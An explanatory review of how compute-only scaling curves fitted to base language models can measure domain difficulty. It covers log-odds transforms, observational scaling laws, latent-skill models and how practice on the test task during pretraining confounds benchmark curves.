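# Compute-only scaling curves from base models as a measure of how hard each capability domain is

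## What a compute-only curve is and what difficulty can mean

A compute-only scaling curve shows how language models' scores in one domain, such as mathematics or factual knowledge, rise with the amount of computation used in their general training. Researchers fit these curves to models not tuned for the domain and use them as a baseline for separating two explanations of uneven progress. When mathematics scores rise faster than writing scores, developers may have worked harder on mathematics, or mathematics may improve more easily with general training.

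Scores of finished products don't separate the two explanations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, all three weighted towards programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields. Answers in both can also be checked automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model's better outputs. The fourth measure, which covers coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suspects that recent training had not focused on that setting, although the measure has only about a year of data from before the change.

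There is some direct evidence that developer effort matters. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceding in January 2026 that the company had put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into reasoning, coding and engineering and had botched the writing. Models of similar overall strength also have different strengths across domains. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, which would be odd if progress depended only on the domain. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* attributes the larger gains in code and mathematics to the ease of checking answers. That is a property of the domain, but it also makes developers' effort more productive, so this explanation involves both.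 Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?*, quotes Jared Friedman of the startup investor Y Combinator, who thinks the reward signals for code damage style, though he gives no measurement.

Existing indices of progress by domain cannot show how hard each domain is. For instance, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* rescales its mathematics and software indices so that each rises at the same overall pace as the general index, so their long-run trends cannot be compared. Pretraining compute provides a scale that is independent of the benchmarks.

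### Models, compute and loss

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Post-training is everything after that, including instruction tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes post-training as the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and improves specific capabilities such as coding. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. The Llama 3 family, for example, has models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

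Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the first stage. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. For the largest Llama 3 model, N is 405 billion and D is 15.6 trillion, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Meta's own figure. The same sum for the largest model in the older Pythia family, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, gives 2.16 × 10^22, roughly 1,750 times less. Many newer models activate only part of the network for each token, and N then counts the active parameters only.

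Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Within a family of models, loss tends to fall along a smooth power law as compute grows. But loss on general text is not enough to predict how many mathematics problems a model will solve. Meta predicted benchmark accuracy in two steps. It first related compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, using small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs, and then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model was only slightly too low.

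### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in this literature:

- MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options and more questions that call for reasoning.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
- MATH Level 5 is the hardest of the five levels in a collection of competition mathematics problems.
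- HumanEval asks for short Python functions and runs tests on the result.
- GPQA covers graduate-level science, with questions that, in the description of *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), resist web search.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.

Sorting these benchmarks into domains takes some judgement. Meta puts IFEval and MMLU under general ability and GPQA under reasoning. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study of how developers respond to benchmarks, uses IFEval for communication, MMLU and GPQA for reasoning, and subsets of MMLU for knowledge. It also pairs each domain with the usual way of investing in it, such as code-specific data and rewards for correct programs in coding, and subject-matter text in knowledge. So "targeting" means different things in different domains, and part of it can happen during pretraining.

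### The procedure

1. Choose untargeted models, meaning models with no training chosen to raise scores in the domain. In practice this usually means base models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assembled 77 of them from 21 families. Their collection includes CodeLlama and StarCoder, whose developers trained them specifically on code. That did no harm to their purpose, but a baseline for coding would have to leave such models out.

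2. Estimate each model's pretraining compute from its parameters and tokens. This drops most proprietary models, whose developers publish neither number.

3. Test every model in the same way, with the same prompts, the same number of worked examples and the same scoring. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model, did this with 54 saved copies from a single pretraining run and found that every benchmark improved, at differing rates. *No Second Run* (2026) shows how easily uniformity slips. In its table of seven base models, the entries for one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, are the best scores over several prompts and protocols. The best of several noisy results will tend to flatter a model, so its place in the table partly reflects the number of tries.

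4. Fit a curve for each domain, typically a straight line between the log-odds of the score (explained below) and the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into scores, and as Ruan and colleagues point out, a single open family usually offers only three to five sizes. Analysts therefore either accept very few points per line or pool families and correct for the differences between them.

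5. Compare the curves, preferably over the same models in every domain, so that an unusually efficient family does not lift one curve and leave another alone.

6. Place targeted models against the curve. The distance between a targeted model's score and the score that the curve predicts for its compute is an estimate of what the targeting added. Researchers can also convert that distance into the extra pretraining compute that would have had the same effect, the compute-equivalent gain.

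The last step needs care about what counts as targeted, because reinforcement learning can raise scores in a domain without targeting it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares one base model with several versions of it after reinforcement learning. On MATH500, a sample of competition problems, the base model scored 71.6% and the trained versions scored between 77.6% and 81.0%. On HumanEval, scores rose from 58.5% to between 78.0% and 84.2%. A version whose training never used a reference answer reached 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the version that learned from checkable mathematics answers. Most of the MATH500 gain therefore came from reinforcement learning in general, but someone who compared the mathematics-trained version only with the base model would have attributed it to work on mathematics.

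Wide scatter around the curve may itself be a sign of targeting. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted scores to compute for 809 models, correcting for developer and release date. Their sample mixes base and post-trained models, so the curve is not strictly compute-only. On MMLU-Pro, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the ratio was 186. Mertens et al. suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

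### Why the curves use log-odds

A percentage score must stay between 0 and 100, so a plot of scores against the logarithm of compute usually forms an S, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and leveling off near the top. Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), straightens the S. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2.

The change matters because equal steps in log-odds produce unequal steps in percentage points. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro. That would raise a model at 10% to about 20%, one at 50% to 69%, and one at 90% to only 95%. Two domains with the same response to compute would therefore seem to improve at very different speeds if one started near the floor.

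Multiple-choice scores first need a correction for guessing, which earns 25% on average when each question has four options. The standard correction, which Epoch AI applied to one of its measures, is (p − g)/(m − g), where p is the raw score, g is the guessing rate and m is the highest attainable score. If m is 100%, a raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%.

Using log-odds still assumes that equal changes in log-odds represent equal improvements. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) argues that other S-shaped functions can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the same models differently. If the same function is applied to both domains, the choice of function doesn't affect which one scores higher at a given compute. It can affect which one appears to improve faster, especially when one curve is near the bottom of its range and the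 other is near the top.

### Four meanings of difficulty

People who call one domain harder than another may have any of four quantities in mind.

The simplest measure of a domain's difficulty is the score at a fixed compute budget, say 10^24 FLOPs, where a lower score means a harder domain. This depends heavily on which questions the benchmark's designers picked. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, but the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 84.5% on GSM8K and 51.9% on MATH.

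Slope is the gain in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. A domain is hard in this sense if extra compute raises the log-odds only slightly, whatever the starting level.

One can also fix a score and ask how much compute a model needs to reach it. That amount falls as training methods improve. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correction for guessing) fell about 50-fold between early 2023 and the end of their data in early 2025.

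The ceiling is the level the curve approaches as compute grows. It may lie below 100% because the answer key contains errors, or because the training data lack something the task requires. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) includes a ceiling in its formula for the Pythia models' results on MATH. The negative logarithm of the success rate equals E + K·C^(−α), where C is compute and E, K and α are fitted constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the success rate levels off at e^(−E). Data from small models give a poor estimate of E because none of these models comes near the ceiling.

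None of these four senses of difficulty describes how hard a task is for people. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own index, which reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems on average.

An invented example shows how the meanings come apart. Let x be log10 C − 22, so that x = 0 at 10^22 FLOPs and each unit is a tenfold increase. Suppose that domain A has log-odds of −1 + 0.8x and domain B has −3 + 1.2x. The scores are then:

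| Compute (FLOPs) | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 27% | 5% |
| 10^23 | 45% | 14% |
| 10^24 | 65% | 35% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 65% |
| 10^26 | 90% | 86% |
| 10^27 | 95% | 95% |
| 10^28 | 98% | 99% |

B scores lower than A at every budget below 10^27 FLOPs, so it looks harder. It also needs more compute to reach 50%, 10^24.5 FLOPs against 10^23.25 for A, a factor of about 18. By slope, however, A looks harder, because each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.8 to A's log-odds and 1.2 to B's. The two scores are equal at 10^27 FLOPs, and B's is higher beyond that. The ranking by compute needed for a set score therefore depends on the score chosen. Reaching 97%, for example, takes about 10^27.6 FLOPs in A and 10^27.4 in B.

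Part of this pattern would not be visible in percentage points. Between 10^22 and 10^23, A gains 18 points and B about 10, so an analyst who had only small models and did not use log-odds would conclude that A responds more strongly to compute. The crossing point is also a reason for caution, because it lies at about 26 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, and predicting it from smaller models assumes that both lines stay straight.

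Now suppose 8% of B's questions have wrong answer keys, which caps its score at 92%, and B's formula gives a model's accuracy on the remaining questions. B then never overtakes A, even though accuracy on those remaining questions still improves with compute exactly as before.

Slope is the most relevant of the four for explaining why mathematics scores rise faster than writing scores, because it measures the rate of improvement. It also depends most on the choice of scale and on having models across a wide range of compute.

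Researchers draw four different conclusions from such curves. Ruan and colleagues conclude that a few shared abilities rise with compute and contribute to every benchmark score. Others hold that base-model scores largely reflect training on the test task (practice on the kind of question a benchmark contains). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that larger base models sometimes score below smaller ones, and instead examines how compute limits the performance models can reach after post-training. The most sceptical researchers think benchmark curves are too irregular to support comparisons between domains.

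## The view that compute raises a few shared abilities

A language model that does well on science benchmarks usually does well on arithmetic and programming benchmarks too. On one view, this happens because every benchmark draws on the same few abilities, in different proportions, and those abilities grow with pretraining compute. On this view, developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. If so, a domain's difficulty depends on which abilities it needs and how fast they grow with compute.

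### Owen's regressions

David Owen's earlier paper, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023), relates benchmark scores directly to compute, without abilities as an intermediate step. Owen collected scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large set of varied tasks, for 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. A scaling law gave an estimate of each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. Owen converted this loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best possible split between a larger model and more data, and then fitted S-shaped curves linking scaled compute to scores.

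To test the curves, Owen fitted them without the highest-compute models and checked how well they predicted those models' scores. For the benchmarks as a whole, the average error was 6 percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in compute. Errors grew when the predictions covered a larger increase, and steep rises were hard to predict from weak models alone. Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some predictions were far off, particularly for tasks with multiple-choice scoring.

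Owen's method fits one curve to models from all developers, which hides large differences between developers. In the data that Ruan and colleagues later collected, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B have the same number of parameters and similar amounts of training text (2.0 and 2.4 trillion tokens), but Llama-2-7B scores 44% on MMLU and Qwen-7B scores 60%.

### Three linked equations

Ruan and colleagues accounted for such differences by assuming that compute raises a few abilities, which in turn raise scores. They gathered their 77 base models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and the ARC Challenge science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to descriptions of everyday scenes. Winogrande tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, and XWinograd does the same in several languages. TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common falsehoods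 on questions that invite them.

The researchers used principal component analysis to look for shared abilities. Each model is treated as a point in a space with eight axes, one for each benchmark. The method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction is a component, and a model's position along it is a single number that combines all eight scores.

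The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues call the first component general capability because it is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second, which they call reasoning, gives extra weight to mathematics and coding. The third mainly reflects programming. In earlier work that they cite, David Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, and Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors explained 82% of the variation on another set of tests.

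Three equations connect these components to compute and to other tasks. For accuracy scores, they are:

B_i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

ln(Y/(1−Y)) ≈ β · S + α

S lists one model's abilities, which here are its positions on the three components. The dot means multiplying each ability by its matching weight and adding the results.

In the first equation, B_i is the model's score on benchmark i, relative to the average model, and γ_i contains that benchmark's weights on the abilities. If the equation holds, three numbers are enough to reconstruct eight scores.

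The second equation relates each ability to compute, C. Each model family f has a starting level in each ability, ν_f, and a rate at which each ability rises with the logarithm of compute, θ_f. Together these describe the family's efficiency.

In the third equation, Y is the score on another task, β contains the task's weight on each ability, and α is a constant that makes the task easier or harder for every model. The equation includes neither compute nor model family, so two models with the same abilities should get the same score, even if one needed ten times as much compute to acquire them.

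The main evidence for the second equation comes from within model families. The first component rose almost linearly with log compute, with R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.9. This held even for BLOOM, a family trained on many languages, and for the code-trained StarCoder. The result is stronger evidence for Pythia, OPT and Qwen1.5, which have seven or eight models each, than for small families like Llama-2, which has three base models, because a line will fit almost any three steadily rising points well. The second and third components also rose roughly linearly with log compute, but the correlation was weaker.

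### How well the forecasts held up

Ruan and colleagues tested the third equation by fitting it to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs), and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models fail at them and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly. The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They made the test harder for the two arithmetic tasks by cutting the compute limit to a quarter of that level and removing GSM8K from the benchmarks that defined the abilities.

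The forecasts matched the rise on all four tasks, sometimes using models that scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from raw compute or model size had much larger errors. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, before a further 20 models came out, and the formulas still gave good forecasts for new models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Some forecasts were less accurate. On a task of converting text into phonetic symbols, for example, the forecast predicted the rise but not its exact shape, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

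Ruan and colleagues forecast the performance of AI agents in a similar way, using instruction-tuned models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks. They held out the top 10% of models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both collections, which suggests that agents depend heavily on programming ability. When the researchers held out a larger share of the AgentBench models, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

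These results are good evidence that tasks share abilities, but weaker evidence that compute determines those abilities. Ruan and colleagues forecast GPT-4's agent score from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they didn't need its training compute, which OpenAI has not published. The third equation can therefore succeed even if the second is wrong. Their forecasts from compute within a single model family were less reliable. For each of Qwen1.5 and OPT, they predicted one task accurately and missed another.

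### What the equations imply for difficulty

Putting the second equation into the third gives a compute-only curve for one task and one family:

ln(Y/(1−Y)) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C + (β · ν_f + α)

The slope is β · θ_f, which multiplies the task's weight on each ability by the family's rate of gain in that ability and sums the results. A domain has a shallow slope if it relies on abilities that grow slowly with compute. Its level at a given compute budget also depends on α and on the family's starting point.

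The equations allow families to differ in more than efficiency. In an invented example, domain A has a weight of 1 on general ability and 0 on reasoning, while domain B has weights of 0.5 and 1. Each tenfold increase in compute raises general ability by 0.8 and reasoning by 0.2 in one family, and raises both by 0.6 in another. Domain B looks harder in the first family, where the slopes are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, but domain A looks harder in the second, where they are 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B.

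The ranking stays the same if one family's gains are a fixed multiple of the other's. For example, if one family gained 50% more in every ability, all its slopes would be 50% higher and their ratios would be unchanged. The relative slope of two domains is a property of the domains themselves only if this narrower version of the view is true.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted slopes. They express a model's compute as the amount a Llama-2 model would need to match it, so the slopes describe only the Llama-2 family. The last column below follows from the published formulas.

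| Task | Log-odds gained per tenfold compute | Compute for a 50% score (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Word unscrambling | 2.00 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Persian questions | 2.32 | 4 × 10^24 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 2.04 | 5 × 10^23 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 1.09 | 2 × 10^25 |

Persian questions have a slightly steeper slope than word unscrambling but need about four times the compute to reach 50%. Most of the figures in the last column are extrapolations beyond the models used in the fits.

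The two GSM8K rows use the same questions and base models, but only one used a prompt containing examples with worked reasoning. That change nearly doubled the slope. The difference is about as large as most of the differences between tasks in the table, so a comparison between domains could easily reflect a difference in prompting.

The weights also don't show which abilities subtraction requires. When Ruan and colleagues translated the subtraction formula back into benchmark scores, XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, had the largest weight, 34.3. HumanEval had 20.4 and Winogrande had −8.0. Taken literally, the negative weight would mean that a model gets worse at subtraction as it gets better at English pronouns. A more likely explanation is that the benchmarks are so closely correlated that weight can shift between them with little effect on the fit. The formula's predictions may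 still be good.

### Two refinements

In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) built a statistical model closer to the narrower version. Each family of language models has its own starting level in each skill, but all families share the same slopes. Parameters and training tokens are separate inputs, because two language models with equal compute can divide it very differently between them. A third term lets the benefit of more parameters depend on the number of tokens. The most flexible version also fits the shape of the curve from skills to scores to the data, instead of assuming a fixed S-shape.

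Because the slopes are shared, data from one model is enough to predict the rest of its family. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this with 12 benchmarks and 30 families. For each test family, they included only the smallest member when fitting and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The average errors were similar to or lower than those from a separate curve for every benchmark. This supports the idea of shared abilities, since replacing 12 sets of slopes with a few common ones did not make the predictions worse.

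Results for the Yi-1.5 family on one set of six benchmarks suggest that most of the improvement comes from correcting for the model family. A single compute curve for all families, as in Owen's method, had an average error of 11.0 points. Giving each family its own starting level cut this to 2.3, and *Sloth*, with three shared skills, reduced it a little further to 1.7. An adaptation of the principal-component method had an error of 3.9. For another family, the same version of *Sloth* was off by 9.5 points.

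In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 285 models in 170 families, counting a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. They treat the families' starting levels as draws from a common distribution rather than estimating each one independently, which lets them calculate the uncertainty in their estimates. They also tie each of four skills to one benchmark that measures only that skill. The skills in their model can be correlated, unlike principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction. Families that start high on BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles drawn from BIG-Bench, also tend to start high in mathematics and common sense, with correlations above 0.5.

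The estimates show how each skill responds to parameters and tokens. One unit of skill is one standard deviation of the differences between families.

| Skill and its benchmark | Effect of parameters | Effect of tokens | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 | 0.38 | 1.22 |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

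The sum shows what happens when a developer increases parameters and tokens by the same factor. Mathematics, common sense and logic then rise at almost the same rate, and instruction following rises at less than half that rate. The sum leaves out the interaction between parameters and tokens, which is small except for instruction following. If the developer adds only tokens, mathematics rises about twice as fast as common sense. Two domains can therefore have different compute-only slopes because of how developers divided their compute between parameters and tokens.

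To test their predictions, Cai and colleagues withheld larger models such as Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B while keeping smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the withheld models' scores fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and for MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. These two intervals were wide mainly because the shared skills leave much of the variation in scores unexplained, so better estimates of the skills would not narrow them much.

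The two refinements differ on whether mathematics depends more on model size or on training data. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, a skill that includes GSM8K and MATH, depends mainly on model size. At 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their formula predicts the best reasoning from a model with 31 billion parameters trained on only 0.18 trillion tokens. At about half that budget, Cai and colleagues' formula predicts the best mathematics from a model with 0.18 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two formulas also favor opposite allocations for common sense. These differences are striking because several researchers worked on both papers and the datasets overlap.

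This may be partly because the skills are not the same. In *Sloth*, reasoning also covers BBH, GPQA and MuSR. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, with a fixed curve shape, one can mix the skills into new combinations and adjust the weights to match without changing any predicted score. The data alone therefore cannot determine which set of skills is the real one. Comparisons of difficulty are safer at the level of benchmarks, because this mixing can change the slope of a skill called "reasoning" but not the predicted slope of any benchmark.

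### Objections and replies

Critics can object that correlations between benchmarks hide differences between domains. When models range from tiny to very large, almost any two tests will correlate because large models do better on both, so the correlation is little evidence of relative difficulty. If one domain has a slope of 0.8 and another 1.2, their log-odds correlate perfectly and a single component describes both, yet the second improves 50% faster. Defenders of the view can accept this, since their equations allow each domain its own slope, but then they can't use a dominant first component as evidence that domains are equally hard.

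A benchmark can also behave differently from the others without lowering the 97% figure much. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks, so those with a wider range of scores count for more. HellaSwag scores run from 27% to 89%, while TruthfulQA scores run only from about 32% to 60%. Within the Pythia family, TruthfulQA scores fell from 48% to 33% as compute increased about 170-fold, while HellaSwag scores rose from 27% to 70%. TruthfulQA contributes so little to the total variation that the three components could describe it poorly and still account for nearly all of the rest. Domains with no benchmark in the set, such as creative writing, cannot affect the components.

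A more direct problem is that the sample includes code-trained families, which do not belong in a coding baseline. CodeLlama, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder supply 14 of the 77 models and have a large effect on the spread of scores. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B further, mostly on code. It scores 34% on HumanEval, against 13% for Llama-2-7B, but is lower on HellaSwag (61% against 78%) and MMLU (31% against 44%). Differences like these help create a separate programming component, which may partly reflect which developers chose to train on code.

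Ruan and colleagues can reply that their equations give each family its own starting level in each ability, so CodeLlama can begin high in programming and low elsewhere without changing the other families' lines. A wide mix of models also helps to separate abilities that would otherwise vary together. This is a good defence for forecasting but less helpful for measuring difficulty. The researchers also note that DeepSeek-Coder and Phi, a family trained on synthetic text, scale differently from the rest. Both begin to benefit from written reasoning earlier but then improve more slowly. If training data can change slopes as well as starting levels, families differ in more than efficiency.

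*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* raises a third objection. It repeats the component analysis on a larger and newer collection of models and a harder set of six benchmarks. Three components again account for about 95% of the variation, but only the first rises clearly with compute, while the curves for the second and third are almost flat. The paper concludes that progress from compute may lie mostly along a single dimension.

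If that also holds for base models, the second and third abilities would add nothing to a domain's slope. The slope would depend only on the domain's weight on general ability and how fast the family gains that ability, so the ratio between two domains' slopes would be the same in every family, as the narrower version requires. Differences along the other components, such as unusual strength in mathematics or programming, would have to come from something other than the amount of compute.

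The result may not carry over directly because the models in *Prescriptive Scaling* are post-trained, and developers can use post-training to improve instruction following or mathematics at any level of compute. That could hide a modest rise in the second component that would be visible among base models. *Prescriptive Scaling* also tracks the 98th percentile of models at each compute level, pooled across families, whereas Ruan and colleagues looked at average trends within families. A component could rise within most families while the pooled 98th percentile stayed flat.

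The flat curves might also have a statistical cause. Scores on some benchmarks begin to improve only in larger models, while scores on others approach their ceiling early. Even if one ability drives them all, the raw scores then follow a bent line instead of a straight one, and principal component analysis needs a second component to describe the bend. That component would rise over part of the range and fall over the rest, with little overall trend. Both effects appear in Ruan and colleagues' benchmarks, where small models score at chance on MMLU and GSM8K and large ones come close to the ceiling on HellaSwag and Winogrande. Repeating the component analysis on log-odds, with only base models and without the code-trained families, would help show whether compute raises several abilities or only one.

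## The view that base-model scores reflect practice on the test task

Using only base models removes the effects of post-training, but not the effects of practice for the benchmarks during pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that pretraining often includes such practice. Models released as base models have had different amounts of training on the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. A raw curve of scores against compute therefore mixes the effect of compute with the effect of practice.

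### How practice gets into pretraining

Developers can train a model on the test task without cheating. They only have to use what they know about the type of test, whereas training on the test data means that the benchmark's own questions are in the training text. For example, a model can get better at MMLU by training on thousands of four-option questions, even if none of them come from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

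The reports on Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo describe adding instruction data, meaning requests paired with good responses, to the pretraining text. The developer of StableLM 2 rewrote part of its pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by testing how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. This last practice is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because every document in the final mixture may be an ordinary web page. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an open version of it, in which a program filters the training data by ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions.

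### The gap between older and newer models

Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared base models trained before and after November of that year. The 56 models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Hugging Face's public leaderboard lists models of this kind as "pretrained", and none of the 56 models' technical reports mentions fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialized dataset), so most analysts would have accepted them all as untargeted.

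The researchers tested the models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this formula to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Scores stay at r until log compute reaches c_e, and then rise by α for each further unit of log compute. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is how much higher newer models score, on average, than older models with the same compute.

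That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Three passes through the mathematics set amount to only 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. After fine-tuning, the lead was about half a point on each benchmark and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained far more from the tuning, and some that had scored at chance level made double-digit gains.

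The result is more precise for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a causal version of the analysis, the lead that practice does not explain is −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The data are still compatible with a real difference of up to 6 points on GSM8K in either direction.

Practice can also distort comparisons between domains, because it adds more to some scores than to others and tends to increase with compute. The newer models in the sample all used at least 7 × 10^21 FLOPs, while many older ones used much less. If a curve is fitted without the date term, some of the benefit of practice would appear as an effect of compute. Suppose the share of newer models rises by 30 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The slope would be too steep by about 2 points on MMLU (0.3 × 7) and 6 points on GSM8K (0.3 × 19),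 and mathematics would seem to respond more strongly to compute than it does.

### Recreating the gap

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides practice, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to produce the same gap using older models alone. They fine-tuned copies of the older models for one pass through the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. They also trained a classifier to distinguish groups of models using only their compute and GSM8K score. It separated newer models from older ones with 74% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the older models had been fine-tuned.

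Another check changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, which compares the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When the same questions were rewritten in the style of MMLU, with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain this lead, since only the format had changed.

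The reverse also worked when MMLU was put in cloze format, which cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at picking a letter from a list but did not necessarily know more. A domain curve for factual knowledge based on ordinary MMLU scores would therefore partly measure skill at multiple-choice tests.

Differences between model families shrank in the same way. Pythia's training text probably contains little that resembles the benchmarks, Llama 2's web text may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's includes instruction data. Before tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance, and Qwen 1.5 was ahead of both other families at any given compute. After tuning, all three followed nearly the same curve. The original differences would appear in Ruan and colleagues' equations as differences in efficiency, but here they seem to have come mostly from practice on the test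 task.

### A cleaner curve that measures something else

Fine-tuning also made the relationship between compute and scores more regular. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of examples and tested them along the way. The table gives the compute at which scores rise above chance and the R² of a linear fit of accuracy against log compute.

| Practice examples | MMLU: leaves chance at (FLOPs) | MMLU: R² | GSM8K: leaves chance at (FLOPs) | GSM8K: R² |
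|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.86 |

On MMLU, the starting point moved from roughly the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of its 410-million-parameter model. An analyst with only small, untuned models would have concluded that MMLU scores do not respond to compute at all. (Researchers disagree about whether such sudden rises are real or depend on how one scores the answers.)

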